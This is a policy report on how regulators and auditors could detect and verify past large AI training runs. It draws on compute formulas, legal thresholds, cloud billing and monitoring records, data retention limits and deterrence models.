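# Detecting past large AI training runs from compute records

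## Training runs, thresholds and what an audit has to establish

Companies build large AI models through training runs, computing jobs that occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. These jobs leave behind bills, usage logs and power readings, and under some proposed designs the chips themselves would also keep records. Several jurisdictions now place legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, and some researchers want similar limits in international agreements. Regulators, hired auditing firms or foreign inspectors who check compliance after the fact will work largely from this evidence. Their findings will depend on how training works, how its computation is counted and what the rule covers.

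### Training, inference and fine-tuning

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that training sets. The developer's software feeds the network a batch of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and the network predicts each next token in a step called the forward pass. In the backward pass, the software calculates how much each weight contributed to the errors. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce those errors. One such cycle is a gradient update. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes policing training through the chips, describes large runs as thousands or millions of these updates. Hundreds or thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs) compute them over weeks or months.

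Each update in a training run starts from the weights that the previous one left, so a developer cannot run the updates in parallel on separate machines. The practical way to save time is to split each update across many chips. The largest models also do not fit into one chip's memory. The chips therefore have to exchange partial results at every step over very fast links, and this is the main technical difference between a training cluster and a warehouse of gaming cards.

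*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that Meta used 16,384 H100s for its Llama 3.1 405B model, while the Chinese company DeepSeek used a cluster of only 2,048 H800s for its V3. State-of-the-art runs usually lasted two to four months. These figures are from 2024 and early 2025, when several companies were already planning clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

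Inference is the use of a finished model to produce answers. It needs only forward passes, and users' requests do not depend on each other, so an operator can spread the work over many smaller sites with much slower links between them. However, the same accelerators can do both training and inference, and a company serving a popular chatbot may keep as many chips busy as a company training one. A large number of busy chips is therefore weak evidence of training.

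Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. It is mechanically the same process as the original run (called pre-training) and differs mostly in size. Erben and colleagues calculate that one fine-tuning stage of Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, against 4 × 10^25 for the original training, a difference of roughly five orders of magnitude. The gap can be much smaller, however, and DeepSeek used around 20% of its R1 model's compute for training after the pre-training stage, to improve the model's reasoning. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers, a program scores them and the software adjusts the weights based on the scores. Generating the answers is inference, so such a run mixes training and inference on the same machines.

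### Two ways to count training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. There are two standard ways to estimate how many a run took. An annex to the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued for its AI Act sets out both. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × L × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, L the length of the run in seconds and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve during the run. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for other chips to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training between 20% and 60%.

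The other way starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the passes described above. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these P should include only the active ones. The formula also ignores some work that grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, where a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the shortcut costs about 6%.

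Take a run of 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's rules. An H100 has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation it delivers 4 × 10^14 per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. Dividing 10^25 by that gives about 6.9 million chip-hours. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so the run needs some 3,200 chips for 90 days. The same arithmetic with other values gives:

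| Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 90 days | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.9 million | 6,400 | 139 million | 64,000 |
| 40% | 6.9 million | 3,200 | 69 million | 32,000 |
| 60% | 4.6 million | 2,100 | 46 million | 21,000 |

A training run takes less time with more chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 10^25 FLOP in just under three days, if the job could use the whole cluster efficiently. With 8-bit numbers, the same chip runs about twice as fast, so the run needs about half the chip-hours. 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a network of 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

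For an auditor, the formulas differ mainly in who holds the inputs. The owner of a data centre, or the cloud company that rents it out, knows how many chips a customer had and for how long. The developer knows the parameter count and the size of the training data, which many developers treat as trade secrets. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulators. They also recommend that developers report the results of both methods so that a regulator can compare them.

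Neither formula specifies which computation to count. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even if the samples were later discarded. (Erben and colleagues argued for leaving synthetic data out, while noting that a recital of the act mentions it.) Providers need not count safety tests, failed experiments that only taught the staff something, the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learned, or intermediate results recomputed to save memory. Chip activity includes this excluded work, so a total based on it will tend to be higher than the legal figure, and an auditor who has only that total cannot simply compare it with the threshold.

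### The thresholds and their legal status

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Lawmakers chose compute because it roughly tracks what a model can do and because developers can estimate it before training. Developers need less compute over time to reach a given capability, but no other measure available before training is clearly better.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set the first prominent threshold. It called for reports to the U.S. government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of any co-located, fast-networked cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, were also to report its existence and location. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of these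 duties now applies.

The EU's threshold, now in force, is 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A general-purpose model that exceeds it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce what the act calls systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also change the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because the current one would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update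 but had not received a commitment.

Some American states have adopted the 10^26 figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026, and its threshold counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois audit requirement on 1 January 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would cover only developers training models above 10^26 operations, was still under revision in late November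 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry, in its notice of the accompanying decree, set the threshold for "high-performance" AI at 10^26 FLOP. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the signed decree left out the safety provisions announced in the draft, so it is uncertain whether the threshold has legal force.

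The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds matters a good deal for detection. At 40% utilisation over the same 90 days, a run would need 3,200 chips to reach the European threshold and 32,000 to reach the American one. Reaching the old American threshold for biological models, 10^23, would have taken only about 32 chips.

### What an audit has to establish

All these laws rely on the developer to estimate the compute and declare it. An audit checks that declaration or investigates why none was made. The operator runs the chips and must show the auditor that a rule was followed. Technical papers call the operator the Prover and the auditor the Verifier. The auditor has to establish that a training run happened, who ran it, how large it was, and that the records are complete.

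To show that a training run happened, an auditor has to rule out other explanations for the same activity. A bill for seven million chip-hours could come from one run of 10^25 FLOP, a year of answering chatbot users, or several hundred unrelated experiments.

An audit has to establish who carried out a training run because the owner of the chips is often not the developer. A cloud company may rent chips to a reseller, which rents them to a subsidiary of the firm that wants the model, and the legal duty usually falls on the firm that wants the model. To address this, the 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trains a large model and who that customer is, and to obtain the same information from their foreign resellers.

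An audit has to add up training runs as well as measure them, because the thresholds apply to a model's cumulative compute, and one model may be the product of several runs, months apart and perhaps in different data centres. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and a fifth of its total compute for later training, the proportion DeepSeek used for R1. The total is about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold, although neither stage reaches it alone. The Commission also accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a developer could honestly declare 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is slightly above the threshold.

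How hard an auditor must look for missing records depends on the kind of operator they expect. An honest operator with careless bookkeeping will have gaps in its records but will help to fill them. An operator that rejects the rule outright can lock the auditor out, but its refusal will be obvious. Shavit designs for a harder case, the "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that will break the rule if it stands to gain, but only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator answers questions and hands over files. It is also sensitive to risk, so a high enough chance of detection may deter it even if the audit would miss some violations. Shavit has in mind both companies under domestic law and states under a treaty, and wants the checks to hold even against government hackers.

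Completeness is probably the hardest of the four to establish against an operator of this kind. The other three concern a run for which the auditor already has some evidence, while completeness requires showing that no other run exists. Genuine records cannot prove this unless the auditor also knows how many chips the operator had. Shavit's scheme therefore has the countries that make the chips account for every one, so that an operator cannot understate its stock. Suppose an operator owns 40,000 H100s and declares 36,000. At 40% utilisation, the other 4,000 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 72 days, and every log from the declared chips could still be accurate.

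## Checking before, during and after a run

If an auditor finds those 4,000 undeclared chips in the second week of the run, the authorities can still shut it down. If the auditor finds them a year later, the authorities can only establish what happened and punish it.

Verifiers can review what a developer plans to train before a run starts, monitor the run in progress, or reconstruct it afterwards from its records and the resulting model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) similarly divides the means of enforcing international AI agreements into approving work in advance, monitoring chips as they run, and auditing declared runs afterwards. Of the eight proposals for such agreements that it compares, seven include on-site inspectors, four require approval before training, and three include rerunning some of the declared work.

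### Checks on plans

Before a run, an auditor can examine budgets, chip orders, cluster designs and small trial runs. Erben and colleagues divide a model's development into six "knowledge points", and at each one the developer knows more about how much compute the run will take.

| Knowledge point | When | What the developer knows | Advantage of notice at this point | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
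| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate model size, the most compute available | Longest time to prepare | Very high uncertainty |
| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | Early notice with basic details | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings and design, tested on small runs | Estimates rest on measurements | Method may still change |
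| 4. Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips | Confident estimate before the main spending | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| 5. Training start | Day 0 | First real figures for consumption and utilisation | Direct measurement | Late for prevention |
| 6. Training completion | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Final compute | Exact figure | Too late to prevent anything |

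They recommend that developers give notice at resource commitment. The AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold, so the deadline depends on when the developer knows. During infrastructure planning, it knows how much compute it could use but not how much it will use. Scaling experiments narrow the estimate, but the training method may still change. At resource commitment, the developer has fixed the configuration and reserved the chips but has not yet spent most of the money. Once training starts, a regulator who objects has to interrupt it. The Commission reasons similarly. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes it as saying that large runs require "upfront allocation of compute resources", which lets a developer foresee that a model will pass the threshold.

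The amount of warning this gives is less clear. The table puts resource commitment no more than two weeks before training, while the study's summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. The study also calls for reports when training ends and when the model is final.

The early notice would list the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest planned duration. A regulator can use these figures in the hardware formula to check the developer's estimate, and an auditor can later compare the bills with the plan. Under the EU rule, though, the developer only has to inform the Commission, not wait for its consent.

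Some training has no clear moment when the developer commits to it. A developer may keep updating one model indefinitely, or continue training a model that another company built. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer give notice when it commits to a programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

A more basic weakness is that a developer who means to break the rule can file nothing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggest a partial remedy in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules. The cloud company could withhold access to its chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government. This would not affect a developer that owns its chips.

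### Checks on a run in progress

A live check uses measurements instead of the developer's forecast, and it can be very quick. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a monitor on the electric current feeding the chips raised the alarm a median of 3.0 seconds after the first training step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method for whole facilities on simulated power readings. It detected at least 96% of the training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When operators used the most effective disguise the researchers tested, the method caught at least 87% of runs over a day.

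An alarm from either instrument shows that training is under way, which is usually legal, but neither instrument counts FLOP. To enforce a threshold, someone has to keep a running total of FLOP for each model.

A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP spread evenly over 90 days occupies about 6,400 H100s at 40% utilisation. It performs about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so it passes 10^25 FLOP on day 45. A notice two weeks before the start would arrive 59 days before the crossing. A live counter would show the crossing on the day it happens, leaving the authorities 45 days to act before the run ends. An audit 30 days after the run ends would take place on day 120, 75 days after the crossing.

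The authorities have less time to act if the run is faster. On 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation, the whole run takes less than six days and passes the threshold during the third, which leaves them less than three days. If someone reads the counter only once a week, they may miss the run entirely. An audit 30 days after the run ends comes only 33 days after the crossing. On very large clusters, a live check therefore helps mainly if somebody can respond within hours. Cloud companies are well placed to do this because, as Heim and colleagues note, they can slow a customer's job or cut off the customer's access.

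Checks on plans are the cheapest of the three, since developers prepare most of the documents anyway. Live checks need equipment at every monitored site, and most of the work it measures will be lawful. Heim and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring for riskier activities and spot checks for the rest. The intrusiveness of live checks depends partly on the available technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. A government that wants strong live checks soon may therefore have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

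Later checks let an authority concentrate on a few cases, but somebody has to store every operator's records in the meantime. In those cases, the auditor may need to see training data and code or interview staff. The EU would have to be selective anyway, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

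The run's total compute is final by the time of a later check, but this advantage is easy to overrate. The developer knows the "exact figure" in the table at completion, but what an auditor can learn depends on which records survive and whether they are genuine.

### What only a later check can do

An auditor checking after a run can start from a trigger, a specific reason for suspicion, such as a model that performs much better than its declared compute would suggest. A language model's errors on unseen text fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises, so Erben and colleagues propose working backwards from benchmark scores to a rough estimate of the compute. This is weak evidence by itself, because better data or a more efficient training method can produce the same scores, so an honest developer that used either would also come under suspicion.

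A contradiction in the developer's own figures is another trigger. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate as evidence of a breach. A small gap is weak evidence because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer who falsifies both figures consistently leaves no gap to detect.

People inside the company may have better information. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox for reports to the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. Engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report violations and answer the office's follow-up questions. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer through a separate channel. The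 public complaints tool does not cover model developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 of the act, which include documenting training compute.

Heim and colleagues compare this kind of enforcement to selective tax audits. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. More than 30 of them went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that other requests concerned safety and security. As Mondaq describes them, neither group of requests was about training compute. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

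After a run ends, an auditor can also combine sources that nobody could have compared during the run, including the developer's declaration, cloud bills, electricity use, accounts from former staff, and the model's performance. A meter at one site measures only that site, and a developer who splits a run between two cloud companies shows each of them only part of it. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to keep records in a standard form. The auditor can also include any fine-tuning done since the main run.

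Stored data can also serve purposes that nobody had in mind when collecting it. If researchers develop a better way in 2027 to recognise training from power readings, an auditor can apply it to readings from 2026. After an accident, investigators can use old usage records to find out who trained the model responsible. Shavit adds that the auditor has a strategic advantage, because the operator has to commit to its account of a run before it knows which tests the auditor will apply. The auditor can keep some of those tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A faked account would also have to pass tests developed after the operator submitted it.

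Checking after a run cannot stop or undo it. Shavit points out that after an illegal run, anyone who holds the weights can copy them undetectably, and that consumer graphics cards are enough to run the model. An auditor also cannot use data that nobody kept or that operators stored only as averages.

The authorities can still act against the company. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists fines and restrictions on access to the European market among the Commission's powers. A market restriction could remove much of the benefit for a company that trained the model to sell it in Europe, but it would have little effect on a government that wanted the model for its own use.

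### Whether later detection deters

Later checks could still prevent violations if developers expect them and decide not to break the rule. A developer that considers only money will comply when

G < p × F

where G is the gain it expects from breaking the rule, p the probability that the authorities detect and punish the breach, and F the penalty. The date of detection does not appear in the inequality. If p and F stay the same and the gain does not grow with time, an audit on day 120 deters as well as an alarm on day 45.

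A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum EU fine of 3% of that, or €300 million. If it could save €30 million by hiding a run from the Commission, a 10% chance of the full fine would cancel the saving. This example is fairly realistic for a reporting rule, because the EU does not forbid training a model above 10^25 FLOP, and a company that conceals one gains mainly by avoiding evaluations and scrutiny.

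The result changes if the rule forbids the run, because the gain then includes the model itself. If the model is worth €1 billion to the company, even certain detection will not deter it, since the gain exceeds the largest possible fine. The authorities would also have to take the gain away, for instance by barring the model from the market. The company then keeps the gain only if it escapes detection, and it complies when

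(1 − p) × G < p × F

With the same figures, p has to exceed 77%. Small companies are harder to deter with fines, because the maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The 90-day run costs about €28 million at an assumed €2 per chip-hour, nearly twice the maximum fine for these companies.

The probability p also tends to be lower than one would expect from the success rate of any one instrument. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a system's overall chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose the route where detection is least likely. If chip logs would expose 90% of illegal runs on declared chips but inspectors would find only 20% of hidden clusters, the overall chance is close to 20%. Detection also has to lead to punishment. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement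 Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and civil-society groups appealed to the Commission, saying that the regime's credibility depends on its using penalties where appropriate.

A state that cheats on an agreement with another state may face no fine. It mainly risks the other side's response and the loss of the safety that the agreement provided. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) weighs the benefit of a higher chance of winning the AI race against the harm of a higher risk of catastrophe, and predicts that a state will defect if the benefit is larger.

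Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds detection to this calculation. In Gan's model two countries, one about six months ahead of the other, have agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. In the main example, which uses illustrative numbers, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. An undetected secret advance is worth 3.2, and the open race that follows a detected one is worth 1.0. Cheating stops paying when

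p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means that p must be at least 32%. Detection can therefore deter without being nearly certain. But at that level a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time, which is poor protection against a government that misjudges the odds or values victory more than the model assumes.

Here p counts only detection that comes before the other country secretly catches up with the leader. Catching up takes 12 months if it begins at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months if it begins a year later, because both countries keep adding chips. If the two countries have equal compute and the same gap in capability, it takes 4.4 months at the start and 2.4 months after a year. The audit on day 120 of the earlier example, just under four months after training begins, would then be barely in time at the start of the pause and too late a year into it.

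Deterrence also fails when the other side would prefer not to respond. Gan repeats the calculation with the much higher accident risks of the scenario that supplies the model's main inputs. With these risks, a renewed race during the first six months of the pause is so dangerous that the leading country would do better to keep waiting even after it discovers the breach. Its threat to resume development is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter a breach.

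A lasting advantage can make later detection ineffective in two ways. It can be worth more than the penalty, in which case higher fines may help. It can also become irreversible before the auditor arrives, and only faster detection helps with that.

Shavit's scheme can be adjusted to catch runs earlier. It takes evidence from a random sample of chips and reliably catches only runs of at least twice the threshold, because traces from the part of a run below the threshold don't show a violation. The 90-day run is just large enough. Shavit chose his example figures to find such a run within 30 days of its end, but he notes that an auditor who wants to catch it earlier can set the target at a fraction of the threshold and sample chips continuously. With a target of 10^24 FLOP, the 90-day run becomes large enough to catch on day 9, and the auditor should find it by about day 39, six days before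 it passes 10^25 FLOP.

This turns a later check into something close to a live one, but by Shavit's formula, a target ten times lower requires about ten times as many chip inspections. The auditor would also detect many lawful runs. An operator whose run has reached 2 × 10^24 FLOP could say that it always meant to stop at 9 × 10^24, so the auditor would have a warning but no proof of a breach. The authorities would therefore need the power to demand the operator's plans or to keep watching the run.

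The same approach works with ordinary bills. If the developer in the example rents its chips, the invoice for the first 30 days shows about 4.6 million chip-hours, enough to reach two thirds of the threshold at 40% utilisation. An auditor who reads it on day 31 has two weeks before the run crosses the threshold.

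## What cloud providers record and how long it lasts

A cloud company's records on a large customer include invoices, account details, readings of power and network traffic and, in some cases, measurements from the chips. The company collects these to bill customers and keep its machines working, and it usually condenses or deletes them once they are no longer needed for either purpose. An auditor who arrives a year after a training run therefore has to rely on the records that engineers and accountants had reason to keep.

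Heim and colleagues divide the information cloud providers may hold into five layers: customer identity, billing, readings from the whole cluster, readings from individual machines, and the customer's own code and data. They drew on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on conversations with the providers. The layers closest to the model would reveal the most about a run, but they are also the ones providers are least likely to hold.

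### Customer identity and bills

Cloud providers collect names, addresses, bank details, tax numbers and sometimes government identity documents from their customers. They also record details of each login, such as the IP address, device, time zone and language setting. Providers need this information to collect payment and detect fraud. It is also an auditor's main way to link a cluster to the legal entity that rented it.

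This layer is also the easiest for a customer to falsify. The name on a contract may belong to a shell company, and Heim and colleagues note that websites were already advertising AI-generated pictures of fake identity documents in 2024. Payment is somewhat harder to disguise, since somebody has to transfer about €28 million for the 90-day run in the earlier examples, but the bank account may still belong to an intermediary. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers apply to customers of this size the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which means finding out who ultimately owns the customer and sometimes commissioning an intelligence report. These checks would be far too expensive for every account, but very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model.

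Bills are much more reliable. A cloud company records which hardware a customer requested and how many hours the customer had it. For machines rented on demand, the record can be accurate to the second. Heim and colleagues rate this information as very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, because the provider generates it from its own systems. A customer would need the provider's help to falsify a bill.

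An auditor can learn from a bill how many chips a customer had, of what type and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the size of any run. The order also shows whether the chips shared a fast network, which a large training run needs and many other jobs do not. Providers often also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in the work.

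However, a bill for reserved machines shows only that they were available. A customer that reserves 4,000 chips for 90 days pays the same whether the chips run constantly or sit idle. The bill also doesn't identify the model, so an auditor who wants to know what the customer did with the chips needs the readings from the machines.

### Readings from the cluster and its machines

Power meters and network equipment supply the cluster-level readings, which engineers use to find faults and plan maintenance. After a run, the power readings show when the machines were busy, and the network records show which machines exchanged data, how much and when. Machines that exchanged large amounts of data throughout the same weeks probably worked on one job, even if the records don't show what it was. An auditor can use this pattern to separate one run from other work on the same bill.

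A customer cannot edit the provider's meters, but it can change what they measure by running its software in an unusual and less efficient way. Heim and colleagues expect this to be expensive. If disguising the €28 million run took a quarter more chip-hours, it would add about €7 million. That may be enough to discourage a company that only wants to avoid paperwork, but probably not a government that wants a secret model.

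Readings from individual machines are more detailed. They include the share of a chip's cores in use and the rate at which data move in and out of its memory. Counters built into the chips record these measurements, and the manufacturer's software can read them. Some providers collect the readings to diagnose problems and use their hardware better. The readings are good evidence of how hard the chips worked. They can also help identify what kind of work the chips did, though this is more difficult.

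Whether the provider can collect chip readings depends partly on the type of rental. Cloud companies often run a control layer, called a hypervisor, underneath the customer's software, and can take measurements from there. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, while the provider still controls the network. The chip readings may then exist only in the customer's files, where the customer can change or delete them. An auditor should therefore establish who collected a reading before relying on it.

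### Code and data

The customer's code, training data and settings would answer most of an auditor's questions directly. Cloud companies do not normally inspect or retain them, because few developers would rent machines from a company that read their files. Heim and colleagues found that providers' terms allow them to access this material without permission only to keep the cluster working or to meet a legal demand. A legal demand is of little use once the customer has erased its rented storage. After a run, the auditor normally has to get this material from the developer.

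"Confidential computing" may eventually let cloud customers prove a chosen fact about their work, such as which dataset they used, without revealing the rest. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area where a customer can run code that the cloud company cannot read. But Heim and colleagues note that nobody has fully tested these methods in commercial use, and that researchers have done less work on training than on checking finished models. The customer would also need to set up the protection before training begins, so it cannot help with past runs that lacked it.

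### How stored readings lose detail

Cloud companies save space by merging older monitoring readings. Amazon's CloudWatch monitoring service keeps readings taken more often than once a minute for three hours, one-minute values for 15 days, five-minute values for 63 days and hourly values for 455 days, according to the AWS reference page *GetMetricStatistics*.

Google's retention periods are longer. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Monitoring quotas and limits*, the company keeps most readings from rented machines at their original frequency for six weeks, then at ten-minute intervals until they are 24 months old. It deletes some other types of reading after six weeks, and most readings about individual programs after 24 hours.

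| Age of the reading | AWS | Google Cloud, most machine readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | One value per minute | Original frequency |
| 1 month | One value per five minutes | Original frequency |
| 1 year | One value per hour | One value per ten minutes |
| 2½ years | Nothing | Nothing |

The loss matters because training often has a rhythm of a few seconds. Suppose that a chip draws 700 watts for eight seconds while it calculates, then 400 watts for two seconds while it exchanges results with other chips, and repeats this for weeks. Its average over each ten-second cycle is

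(8 × 700 + 2 × 400) / 10 = 640 watts

A minute contains six full cycles and an hour contains 360, so the one-minute and hourly averages are also 640 watts. A chip that drew a steady 640 watts would produce the same averages, as would one that alternated between 16 seconds at 700 watts and four seconds at 400. Because many patterns produce the same averages, no later analysis can recover the original pattern from them.

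Detecting a regular cycle requires more than two readings per cycle, which here means more than one every five seconds. AWS's system keeps readings that frequent for only three hours. Google lets customers store at most one value every five seconds for measurements they define themselves, so even the original readings would be slightly too infrequent.

AWS also reports the lowest and highest value in each period. If the original readings were frequent enough, an auditor could still learn a year later that the power moved between 400 and 700 watts during a particular hour, but not how often it changed or in what order the values occurred. AWS's support site, re:Post, warns customers about a milder version of the same problem, in which a graph that shows spikes over a single day can become a flat line over a week.

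Hourly values still show how long the work lasted and how large it was. Over 90 days, each chip has 2,160 of them, enough to show when a cluster became busy, when it stopped and whether it paused for half a day in between. As records age, the evidence about what kind of work the chips did therefore degrades much sooner than the evidence about how much they did.

If an auditor arrived 120 days after the start of the 90-day run on 6,400 chips, AWS's system would have hourly values for the first 57 days of the run and five-minute values for the last 33. Google's would still have the original readings for the last 12 days and ten-minute values for the rest. AWS would have deleted everything by day 545.

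Storage costs do not force companies to delete these data, at least for a few important customers. One power reading per second from each of the 6,400 chips comes to about 50 billion readings over the run. At eight bytes each, they take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Companies delete such data mainly because they have little use for them. Baer (2019), a product manager at Google Cloud, explained the company's six-week limit at the time by saying that monitoring data are often most useful to operators when they are recent.

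Audit logs record administrative actions, such as which account started a group of machines, and can link a person to a cluster. AWS lets customers view the past 90 days of these events by default, and Google Cloud keeps its log of administrative changes for 400 days.

Job schedulers, the programs that assign work to machines, may hold even more useful records, listing every job's owner, size, start and end. Slurm, a scheduler common on research and AI clusters, keeps job records in its accounting database indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit. Kubernetes, another widely used system, deletes its event records after an hour by default. But on rented machines, the customer often runs the scheduler and can rename or remove the entries. Invoices tend to last longest, because tax and accounting laws generally require both parties to keep them for several years.

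The retention periods for monitoring data apply to services that cloud companies offer customers. The companies may keep their internal readings for longer or shorter, and Heim and colleagues report only that providers retain records for as long as regulations or their own business require. An authority that suspects a large run should therefore ask the provider early to stop deleting data, even if the authority does not yet know exactly which readings it needs.

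### Companies that own their data centres

A bill is hard to falsify because the provider and the customer are separate companies, each with its own copy. Many of the largest developers train on their own machines, so they lack this protection. The research team may pay the data-centre team through internal accounts, but both sets of books belong to the same company, and no contract with an outsider records how many chips the team had or for how long.

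A company that trains AI in its own data centre may have excellent power and chip readings, and it also holds all the code and data, which a cloud provider would not. If it is honest, it could therefore give an auditor a fuller account than any cloud provider could. But the company also decides what to measure and when to delete records, and the auditor has no outside copy for comparison, so a dishonest company might supply a complete and consistent set of false records.

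Close partnerships raise a similar concern. In 2024 Heim and colleagues argued that partners with financial ties, such as OpenAI and Microsoft or Anthropic and Amazon, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They want rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, protection for whistleblowers and, where necessary, direct inspections by the regulator. They also insist that a company should not escape record-keeping duties by describing its use of chips as internal. This rule would give auditors records in the same form as those for a cloud customer, although the company would still be the only source.

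Even a developer that owns its servers may rent space for them in someone else's building. The building's owner then has a record of how much power the tenant used, though it may know nothing about the work. An advisory on Mondaq, written before the American rule of November 2026, warns such landlords that export controls may now concern them. It advises them to know which chips they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose.

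Governments are also collecting more information about data centres. EU rules require the owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic. The 6,400 chips in the example draw about 4,500 kilowatts at full power, so a site housing them would be well above the threshold. An auditor cannot use annual totals to date a run or separate it from other work, but can compare them with the company's own readings. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

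### What the law requires companies to keep

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it. When a model passes the compute threshold, the developer's notice under Article 52 must include the information that shows this.

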